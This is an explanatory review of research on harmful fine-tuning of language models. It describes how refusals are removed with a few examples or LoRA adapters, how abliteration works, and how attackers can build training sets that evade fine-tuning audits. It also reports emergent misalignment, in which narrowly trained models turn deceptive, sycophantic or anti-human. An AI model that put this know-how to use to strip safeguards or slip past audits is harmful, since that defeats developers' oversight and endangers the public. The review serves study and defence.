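# Can attackers fine-tune one harmful capability into a language model without changing the rest of it?

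## What harmful fine-tuning is and what an attacker needs to preserve

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples or tasks. Companies use it to make a general model better at their own work, such as answering insurance questions or writing code in a house style. Harmful fine-tuning uses the same tools to make a model assist with harm. It can stop the model from refusing requests that its developer trained it to treat as harmful, add skill in areas such as weapons or cyberattacks, or do both. Even narrow training data can have broad effects, because every answer depends on the same set of numerical parameters, called weights, and training on one subject alters weights that other subjects depend on. Collateral change is any change in the model outside the skill or compliance the attacker trained for.

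Developers rely heavily on models refusing harmful requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released recent models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. In an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain, the trained-in safeguards are part of the downloaded parameters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of releasing such a model as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. If retraining a model for harm reliably ruined it or made it behave in visibly strange ways, that would provide some protection without anyone having to design it.

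### How developers make a chat model

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Most of the model's knowledge of subjects like chemistry and programming comes from this stage. The resulting base model continues text well but is a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

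Post-training turns the base model into something people can talk to. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully documented open model, describes the usual sequence. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations comes first, followed by preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on the model's own scored attempts. The order varies. Apertus, one of the open models that *Represented but misread* (2026) follows stage by stage, had its reinforcement learning before its preference tuning.

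Developers teach refusal during these later stages, alongside helpfulness. If they leave it out, the result is a helpful-only model, which answers every request. An attacker usually starts from the released chat model rather than the base model. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Shadow Alignment* that base models follow instructions badly, so a chat model is easier to misuse. The attacker therefore wants to keep nearly everything the developer added in post-training except refusal.

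### What fine-tuning does to the weights

The commonest method uses example answers. The trainer supplies prompts, each with the answer the model ought to give, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until those answers become likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

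θ is the model's original weights and Δθ is the change to them. Each of the m examples has a system prompt s (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), a user message u and a target answer a. The negative logarithm is large when the model gives the target answer a low probability, and it shrinks toward zero as that probability approaches one.

Every term in the sum refers to a training example, so nothing in it penalizes changes to the model's arithmetic, manners or other refusals. These stay the same only to the extent that the weight changes happen not to affect them, unless the trainer adds data or penalties to preserve them.

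In fine-tuning by reward, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The trainer needs a way to recognise a good answer but doesn't have to write one, so the method suits tasks such as solving a puzzle or getting a program to run. It can also train a model to refuse less often. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, rewarded OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts.

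Either kind of training can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. A layer ordinarily multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, giving h = Wx. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, explain that LoRA freezes W and computes h = Wx + BAx, where training changes only the thin matrices B and A. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. A square W with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536 at rank 8.

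A small adapter can cause a large change in behaviour. The added term BAx enters the layer's output for every input, whatever the conversation is about. *Badllama 3* (2024) describes an adapter file of under 100 megabytes that removes the safeguards from any copy of Meta's Llama 3 when attached to it.

### Willingness, capability and persona

An attack can change three things about a model, and it helps to see each of them move alone.

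Willingness is whether the model will help. Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B in a way that changed its willingness but apparently not its knowledge. The model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%) before fine-tuning and 5 of them (0.6%) afterwards, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, went from 0.62 to 0.63.

Capability is what a model can do when it tries. Suppose a security firm fine-tunes a model to find flaws in the firm's own software. The model gets better at finding flaws in anybody's software, but it still refuses the same requests in the same tone. The firm intends no harm, and Wallace and colleagues point out that training for ordinary science or security work can produce dangerous skill as a by-product. The difference between capability and willingness also matters to attackers, because removing refusals gives them only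 what the model could already do. If the model never learned some difficult procedure, a compliant version may give a confident wrong answer.

A model's persona is the stable character, values and manner it shows across unrelated conversations. A retailer might fine-tune a support assistant to be always cheerful and to go by a brand name, while its knowledge and refusals could stay the same.

In practice, fine-tuning usually changes more than the trainer intended. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions, the share of harmful test requests whose responses received the worst harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Fine-tuning can also change a model's persona unintentionally. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave harmfully on unrelated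 prompts.

Studies from the last months of 2023 showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model willing to answer harmful requests. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, at a cost of under $0.20. The share of 330 harmful requests whose answers received the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned eight open chat models from five organisations on 100 examples. The rate at which the models violated their safety rules on test questions rose from between 0% and 25.5% to between 98% and 99.5%, although the questions came from categories absent from the training data. No model's average across six ability benchmarks fell by more than about a point. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) used 340 examples to raise GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from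 6.8% to 94.9%, while its MMLU score fell from 0.820 to 0.813. Some had expected GPT-4, then the strongest model available, to hold up better. Together, these results established that a few hundred examples or fewer can remove refusals while leaving benchmark scores mostly intact. They provide little evidence about persona, because the teams scored harmful answers, benchmark questions and ordinary instruction-following, and did not look for a change of character.

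### Who holds the model

What an attacker has to preserve depends on who else gets to look at the result.

Take first a person who has downloaded the weights and means to use the model privately. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe how lopsided this contest is: the developer acts once, before release, and the attacker then chooses the data, the method and how long to train. They also say what counts as winning. The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability, and a model that has lost its fluency, coherence or usefulness is a failure even if everything it produces is harmful. (Coherence means that an answer makes sense and responds to the prompt, a separate matter from whether it is harmful.)

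*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive retraining, builds the same condition into its scoring. The researchers tried forty training configurations for each pairing of a model and an attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general ability test, by no more than a tenth. For each of the 21 open models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the limit on lost ability, some models scored as harmful but were probably too damaged to give practical help.

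A private attacker can run the same kind of search at home and discard the bad runs. If a side effect spoils nine attempts out of ten, the attacker loses some computing time, and *Badllama 3* reports that stripping refusals took minutes in 2024, down from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022. Teaching a new skill takes more resources, so failed runs matter more there. An attacker who is the model's only user doesn't care whether it has become rude or now answers questions about fraud as well as viruses. A change in persona matters to this attacker only if it makes the model's help unreliable, since a model that gives everyone bad advice could give it to the attacker too.

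An attacker who uses a fine-tuning service is much more constrained. The provider keeps the weights, receives the training data, runs the training, and can test the new model against the old one before deploying it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, automated this inspection by giving a language model access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning, then asking it for a risk score. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of audits of benign models, it caught 56.2% of audits of attacked ones. A standard set of harmful questions, used alone, caught 19.4%. The attacks were hard to detect, since attackers can compose training sets in which no single example looks harmful.

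An attacker whose model might be inspected has reason to care about side effects that a private user can ignore. An inspector might notice that the model has stopped refusing harmful requests on unrelated subjects, become colder, or started making odd boasts in reply to harmless questions. The attacker also needs the model to be competent enough to be useful.

OpenAI, whose service the 2023 experiments used, is restricting this route. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning lost self-serve access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Other fine-tuning services remain, such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, which works on open-weight models, including very large ones, as InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports. An attacker refused access to Tinker could still download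 an open model's weights and train it elsewhere, given the hardware.

Other people distribute altered models. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards deliberately removed on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, between January 2024 and March 2026. Other uploaders had compressed and reposted them 8,164 times, so deleting one upload does little to reduce a model's availability. Many of these models came not from fine-tuning but from abliteration, which suppresses the internal signal associated with refusal and needs no training on harmful answers. Of the ten open models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), nine already had public versions with refusals removed. A person who wants only compliance can often download such a version instead of training one, so training matters most to people who want a skill the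 unaltered model lacks.

Most of the uploaders in that count don't hide that their models lack safeguards. 10a Labs found the models largely by searching for words that signal this, and a model advertised as uncensored doesn't need to pass for the original. Its maker still has some reason to care about persona and coherence, because strangers won't keep using a model that is unpleasant to use. Someone who wanted to pass off a harmful model as the original to unsuspecting users would have to preserve the most, since the copy would need to match the original's ability, manner and everyday refusals. Keyword searches would tend to miss such a model, so the count is weak evidence of how many exist.

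### Spillover that limits and spillover that betrays

Collateral change could hinder an attacker in two ways. It could make the model too incoherent, forgetful or unreliable to be useful, or it could leave traces that a provider or user notices. Evidence about one of these problems is often little help in judging the other.

Some side effects of harmful fine-tuning expose the tampering without making the model less useful to the attacker. For example, a model might write working malware but express contempt for humanity when asked about dinner. Losing refusals on other subjects also hardly limits the attacker, but it is the kind of change that safety tests detect. Training can also damage a specialised ability that the attacker needs but no routine test covers, which limits the attacker without exposing the tampering.

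A trace in a fine-tuned model is good evidence of an attack only if honest fine-tuning seldom leaves the same one. Yet harmless data eroded refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments, and Egler and colleagues attributed part of their auditor's error to real but unintended weaknesses in models that innocent customers might have made. When an attacker runs the model on a private machine, nobody else can look for traces, so the only side effects that can protect anyone are those that make the model worse at what the attacker wants.

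## How side effects are measured and how large they usually are

Most measurements of how far the effects of narrow training spread come from research on emergent misalignment. The team that discovered the effect in 2025 asked its fine-tuned models open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another language model, called the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how well it fitted human values) and separately for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Most later studies report the share of such answers as the misalignment rate, often using the same eight questions.

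*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposed a replacement called EMERGE. It tracks eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and also measures how training changed a model's ability, coherence and refusals. Its results are a good guide to how large side effects usually are when the training data consists of bad answers, but a weaker guide to what happens when an attacker trains on accurate ones.

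### Problems with the usual score

The misalignment rate depends heavily on how answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored fixed sets of answers under different settings. For one model, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether an answer exactly on a threshold counted. For a model fine-tuned on legal data, including answers that scored exactly 30 raised the rate from 26.87% to 42.00%, so about 15% of the answers must have received that score. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a researcher's blog post, describes a similar test in which three judges gave rates of 9.85%, 5.75% and 0.50% for the same set of about 400 answers. Neither test establishes which judge is right. A rate of 5% in one study and 10% in another may therefore reflect differences in scoring rather than any difference between the models.

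Low rates of misaligned answers are also hard to interpret because harmless training can produce them. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 examples of unpopular taste in art, music and architecture, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. The rate was 4.5% after training on 200 correct answers that involved excrement. Another team had measured 4.0% after training on insecure code. A rate of about 5% is therefore not enough to conclude that anyone trained the model on harmful data.

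Some answers that judges mark as misaligned don't reveal a change in the model's values. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on several ordinary data sets and read the flagged answers. A model trained to write database queries replied to people's questions with database queries. A model trained on fiction answered a worried scuba diver in a rambling literary style. One trained on customer support told a user that putting a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet was safe, apparently out of ignorance. When Hao and Andrews described the training data to the judge and told it to disregard style carried over from that data, it marked a smaller share of answers as misaligned.

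*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post by researchers who build misaligned models for study, acknowledges that the usual rate doesn't directly measure how broad the misalignment is either. In their own check, 90% of the misaligned answers from a model trained on reckless sports advice had nothing to do with sport, which suggests that its misalignment was broad.

Coherence needs a separate score because a judge looking for harm may mark gibberish as harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that without a minimum coherence score, the misalignment rate rises whenever fluency falls. Most teams drop incoherent answers, which creates a smaller problem because the rate then depends on how many answers are left. If 25 of 100 answers are incoherent and 15 of the coherent ones are misaligned, the misalignment rate is 20% among coherent answers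 but 15% among all answers. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) keeps incoherent answers in the total for this reason. EMERGE drops them, and many of its models became much less coherent, so its rates are based on fewer answers.

### What EMERGE tests

The eight behaviours are abusive content, anti-human sentiment, deception, discrimination, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Domingues and colleagues took 3,202 test items from existing benchmarks, about 400 for each behaviour, and wrote a separate scoring guide for each one. For deception, the judge decides whether the answer contradicts a fact the judge can see, which is a much better-defined task than deciding whether the answer fits human values.

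The team fine-tuned eight open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on each of thirteen training sets. All 104 runs used LoRA with the same settings. The models answered each test item ten times. Two judges, one from Meta and one from OpenAI, scored the answers, and the team averaged the changes in score.

A model that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice has merely learned the task. To keep such cases out of the results, the team sorted every test item by subject and removed any item whose subject appeared in even one training example. At least 85% of the items remained for ten of the training sets, and about half remained for three sets that covered many subjects. For two sets that trained sycophancy or hallucination directly, the team left the trained behaviour out of the average.

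For twelve of the thirteen sets, Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned a matched benign control on the same prompts with good answers. If the prompts or fine-tuning itself caused a change, the control would show it too.

The results come as shifts. For each behaviour, the team compares the rate of bad answers before and after training and divides the rise by the room there was for a rise:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{rate after} - \text{rate before}}{1 - \text{rate before}}$$

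Suppose a model gives discriminatory answers 10% of the time before training and 28% afterwards. The rate has risen by 0.18 out of a possible 0.90, which is a shift of 0.20. On balance, training has made a fifth of the model's acceptable answers discriminatory. A shift of 0 means no change, 1 means that every answer is now bad, and a negative number means that the model improved.

The division makes behaviours with different starting points comparable, but it magnifies changes in a behaviour that was already common. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave deceptive answers to 70% of the deception items before any fine-tuning, because those items pressure the model to deny facts. A rise of only 12 percentage points therefore gave it a deception shift of 0.425.

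### How large the changes were

The table shows averages over the thirteen training sets. The overall average, dangerous content and CBRN columns show shifts, and the coherence, capability and refusal columns show changes in percentage points.

| Model | Average shift | Dangerous content | CBRN | Coherence | Capability | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.643 | 0.176 | −23.0 | −6.7 | −6.3 |
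| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.275 | 0.080 | −11.1 | −1.7 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.172 | 0.036 | −26.5 | +1.0 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.083 | 0.035 | −14.2 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.105 | 0.024 | −16.7 | −5.9 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.088 | 0.053 | −12.9 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.000 | −0.9 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

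In five of the eight models, training on one narrow kind of bad answer caused an average shift of about 0.2 to 0.3, meaning they lost between a fifth and a third of their acceptable behaviour on other subjects. Ministral-3-14B lost more than half.

Fine-tuning itself is unlikely to have been responsible, because the controls shifted by −0.023 on average, compared with 0.233 for the models trained on bad answers. The exception was Ministral-3-14B, which shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code is the only control that does not share its prompts with the harmful set, so part of Ministral's shift after training on insecure code may come from training on code in general.

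**Coherence** fell by 11 to 27 points in six of the models. This is the change most likely to bother an attacker. Yet Qwen3-8B, which lost the most coherence, scored a point higher on the capability tests. Those tests are science exam questions, school maths problems and instructions whose completion a program can check, and a model may do well on them and still be incoherent in open conversation.

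Some of the lost coherence may come from the style of the training data. When a source offered several versions of a dataset, Domingues and colleagues chose the most blatant one. Six of the datasets come from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which describes many of its blatantly wrong answers as cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Models trained on this material were more likely to give absurd or satirical answers, which Wang and colleagues count as incoherent. A model trained on sober and accurate instructions might lose less coherence.

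**Capability** scores changed by less than two points in six of the eight models, which fits the 2023 experiments that removed refusals and left benchmark scores almost intact. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9. Domingues and colleagues warn that lost ability may explain part of Ministral's large shift in behaviour, since a model that can no longer give the right answer can look deceptive or prone to hallucination. Lost ability can't be the main explanation for all the models, because Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much with a much smaller shift, and across all the runs lost ability correlated only weakly with these behaviours (the strongest correlation was −0.27).

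Averages over the thirteen sets also hide some large losses. Training on bad legal advice lowered science exam scores by 10.6 points, averaged over the models. Training on wrong maths solutions lowered maths scores by 22.6 points, but the team excluded that figure from the average because maths was the trained subject. None of the three tests covers the long programming tasks or laboratory planning that an attacker might care about.

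**Refusal** rates changed by at most 6.3 points in either direction. That is surprisingly little for Ministral-3-14B, whose dangerous-content shift was 0.643. One likely reason is that about half the test items, including trivia questions and ambiguous stories, contain nothing to refuse, which dilutes any drop in refusals of the dangerous requests. Another is that a model can respond to a dangerous request without refusing or helping much, for example by discussing the subject in general terms. If training replaces such responses with detailed instructions, the rate of dangerous answers rises but the refusal rate doesn't change.

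**CBRN** help increased the least, with no model's average above 0.176, but this is not evidence that the models remained unwilling to help with weapons. The judges were unreliable on CBRN. Each scored 0.30 for agreement with human labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the margin of error included zero. Four of the training sets left too few CBRN items to score. Most of the items were factual questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, and a model that has learned to give false answers may get them wrong even if it is willing to help.

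### What one overall rate leaves out

Domingues and colleagues also asked all 104 models the usual eight questions. The eight models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Training on wrong maths answers also produced a rate of 0.00, although deception had shifted by 0.31, so a provider who relied on the eight questions would have passed both sets of models.

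The old rate, based on eight questions, correlates strongly (0.84) with the average shift in EMERGE, so it gives a fair idea of how much a model has changed overall, but it is much worse at showing what has changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, the two models typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest apart, which is four times what chance variation in the test items would produce. That behaviour was usually deception. Longer lists of questions, such as the 240 prompts in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), reduce the effect of chance, but a single total can still hide an increase in one behaviour.

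The discrimination result of 0.18 is good evidence that behaviour changed while the usual score stayed at zero, but weaker evidence that the models became prejudiced. Each discrimination item is a short story about two people from different groups, followed by a question the story doesn't answer, such as which of them did something wrong. The correct response is that nobody can tell, and naming either person counts as stereotyping. A model that training has made quicker to commit to an answer would do worse on these items even if its attitudes hadn't changed. Insecure code is also the set without a prompt-matched control.

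### A null result and other limits

Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of 0.001 and nothing else about it moved either, apparently because the training had almost no effect on it. Its result is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could retrain it without side effects. Domingues and colleagues checked whether the models had learned the behaviour that the hallucination and sycophancy sets were meant to teach. Six clearly had, with shifts of 0.48 to 0.995 for hallucination and 0.22 to 0.83 for sycophancy. For Qwen3.8-27B both shifts were zero to two decimal places, and for Gemma-4-31B they were 0.01 and 0.05.

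The check is rough, because removing the trained subjects left only 23 hallucination questions and 71 sycophancy questions. Still, a model that didn't learn the trained behavior can't be used to measure how far that behavior spreads. The bottom two rows of the table are therefore poor evidence that harmful training stays narrow in newer models.

The team suggests that Qwen3.8-27B's architecture is the cause. In most language models, every layer uses attention, a mechanism that lets the model draw on earlier words. Qwen3.8-27B uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers and a different mechanism, called a state-space model, in the other 48. The LoRA setup did not train that mechanism, so it may have had too little influence on the model. Nobody has confirmed this, and an attacker who had the same difficulty could train other parts of the model.

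The training method can greatly affect the side effects. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the original weights, on Qwen2.5-32B. Training on insecure code made the model broadly misaligned with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. EMERGE includes only one LoRA configuration, so its shifts might differ with another method.

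Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on each set once, with a single random seed, so their error margins account for chance variation in the test items but not in the training. A second run could change the size of a shift or the order of models with similar results. They left out mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word, so the models they tested from Meta and Mistral were less capable than those companies' best. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the four models that have it.

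The automated judges are another weakness. Their agreement with human labels averaged about 0.6 over the eight behaviours, and the labels came from one person. The ranking of the models is more reliable than any single figure. Both judges put the eight models in the same order, and across fifteen combinations of the coherence and misalignment thresholds, only models with similar scores changed places.

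### None of the thirteen sets teaches a weapons or cyber skill

The six training sets from Wang and colleagues contain wrong advice on cars, careers, education, finance, law and science. Others contain bad medical advice, wrong maths, objectionable political opinions, flattery, invented facts and malicious replies. None of these sets would make a model better at designing a weapon or breaking into a computer.

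The insecure code set is closer to cybersecurity. It pairs 6,000 requests for ordinary Python programs with answers that contain security flaws. A model trained on it might sabotage its users' software, but it has not practiced finding or exploiting flaws in other people's programs. The malicious set is also close, since 553 of its 4,681 examples are labeled "security". In EMERGE, that label covers advice on things like passwords and home networks. Requests for attack code belong under "code", which has six examples, and the set as a whole is meant to make a model malicious rather than skilled.

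An attacker who wants a capable assistant would train on answers that are correct and harmful. The harmful sets in EMERGE mostly contain answers that are harmful because they are wrong, and the controls contain answers that are correct and harmless. The controls barely changed the models, which might suggest that accurate training data has smaller side effects. But accurate instructions for hurting people could train a model to act as if it serves malicious users, which might have side effects as broad as those of bad advice. The EMERGE results don't show which of these is true.

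The capability results also don't carry over directly to an attacker who trains on accurate data. Training a model to give wrong answers may well lower its exam scores, and the models trained on bad answers did lose 1.4 points on average, while the controls gained 0.1. Such an attacker could reasonably hope for a smaller loss on related subjects and a gain on the trained one. Measuring these effects requires training a model on the dangerous skill and then testing its other capabilities.

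## Training a model for biological and cyber skill

OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cyberattacks, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, which is a poor guide to what the model can do after an attacker retrains it.

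OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become, and wasn't trying to add one skill without changing the rest of the model, so it measured gains much more carefully than side effects.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure US dollar computing budget. Such an attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could afford extensive further training. Most people who remove refusals from a downloaded model have far fewer resources.

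To play the attacker, the team trained gpt-oss with the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, they expected the added training to improve it specifically in the dangerous subjects without dramatically changing its general ability.

The team judged the results against the "High" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team also compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They left out the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far below High in it and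 they doubted that a little more fine-tuning would close the gap.

### Removing refusals

In the first stage, the team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate on them fell to near 0%. With slightly adjusted training settings, the model also performed as well as before on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

OpenAI's result shows that the 2023 findings on removing refusals also hold for a reasoning model and for training by reward. But the paper's main text gives no GPQA scores from before and after this stage, so the score could have dropped by a point or two.

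### What biology training added

For the biology version, Wallace and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning and gave the model a web browser, because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially improves results on biological risk tests. The training data combined biology questions, browsing tasks, exercises in spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, and the prompts from the anti-refusal stage. The team says assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice would have.

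The table compares the result with human experts' scores on the four main tests. For two of the tests, OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives two expert scores, the lower for individual experts and the higher for their consensus.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert mark | Biology version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
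| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers on obscure practical knowledge | 63% and 80% | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% and 54% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below |

The rise on Gryphon Free Response is large partly because the released model refused to answer and so scored zero. It seldom refused on the other three tests, which ask about ordinary laboratory work. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology version's improvement to the loss of refusals and to the browsing tool. The specialised biology training therefore seems to have contributed less. Even with extra data aimed at protocol errors, the model remained worse than the experts at finding them.

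The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. (In the model card, which gives results for a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 scored higher on Tacit Knowledge too.) SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the biology version performed about as well as o3 on these, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and manual probing, and found the model less reliable than o3 overall.

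The other open-weight models came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the existing danger. The team neither fine-tuned the other models maliciously nor gave them the same tools, so their scores probably understate what an attacker could get out of them. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion about how much danger gpt-oss adds.

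Wallace and colleagues also tested whether gpt-oss had learned less biology during pretraining, when OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets to about half their usual weight. The team compared it with OpenAI's closed model o4-mini, which had not had the same cut and performed about equally well on general benchmarks. If the cut had mattered, o4-mini should have done better on biology. After the team removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training data, the two models scored about the same on biology.

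The result suggests that halving biology data does little to make a model safer. The team suggests that attackers, in turn, might not gain much quickly by putting the missing data back. But the result comes from one pair of models that may differ in other ways, and a model can still learn plenty from half the text on a subject. The team also acknowledges that further pretraining on the filtered documents might raise the model's ability beyond what reinforcement learning achieved.

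### Why cyber training added so little

The cyber version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string, often by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. The challenges came from high school, college and unclassified collections, and covered areas such as cryptography, reverse engineering and flaws in web applications. The model worked at a command line with security software installed, and could browse the web except for sites that contained solutions.

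Wallace and colleagues kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and counted one as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Training raised the model's score on these challenges slightly, but within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's model card, the cyber version scored 3 percentage points below o3.

The hardest tests were five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to plan and carry out an attack from start to finish. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0%. The paper implies that hints allowed some success, but the model card reports that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

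Browsing and the removal of refusals had helped most in biology, but they were of little use on the cyber tests. The original gpt-oss never refused on these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The cyber version made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases, and found something that advanced the task in only 4%. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools, ignoring useful hints and giving up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. The team had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks of this sort, and training on 264 security puzzles did little to improve how it handled them.

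The team then tried other methods, including training on successful solutions from a stronger internal model and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None improved results by more than four percentage points. Retrying could help, but they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

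*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found much larger gains on a different set of capture-the-flag challenges, where an attacker could improve an agent's performance by more than 40% with less than $36 of computing. The attacker could spend that money on adapting the agent beforehand or on more attempts during the test, and repeatedly refining the prompt showed the most potential. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's test already allowed 12 attempts and that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively. Retries and better prompts don't alter the weights, so an attacker who uses only these methods doesn't risk changing the rest of the model.

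The flat cyber result may be partly due to OpenAI's choice of data and tools. Wallace and colleagues had many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model fairly simple tools. They point to earlier work in which a system that divided a task among several agents did better. Their experiment is good evidence that training on a modest set of security puzzles didn't turn gpt-oss into a capable attacker, but weaker evidence that no training could.

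### Unlocking a skill and adding one

A released model's test scores depend on both its ability and its willingness to answer, so a rise after harmful fine-tuning may come from unlocking a skill the model already had or from adding a new one. To separate these two effects, researchers can first make a helpful-only version and then measure any further gains against it.

Comparing the biology version with the released model on Gryphon Free Response would greatly exaggerate how much biology the model had learned. In cybersecurity, the helpful-only stage did not affect the test results because the model was already willing to attempt the tasks, so any gain would have had to come from new skill.

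A more recent closed model from OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber, illustrates the same distinction. It is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted security professionals, and it refuses their requests far less often than Sol does. *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI assessed both models as High for cyber capability but below Critical, the next threshold. According to The Next Web, the permissive version did worse than the standard one on vulnerability discovery and report writing. OpenAI attributes this to the model's shorter, less detailed reports, so the lower score may reflect style more than skill at finding flaws.

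Removing a model's refusals probably carries a different risk of collateral change than adding a new skill. Removing refusals can take only a handful of examples, which leaves few opportunities to damage anything else. Adding a difficult skill takes more data and more training, all on one subject. An attacker may also need to restore knowledge that the developer deliberately left out. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data from the model.

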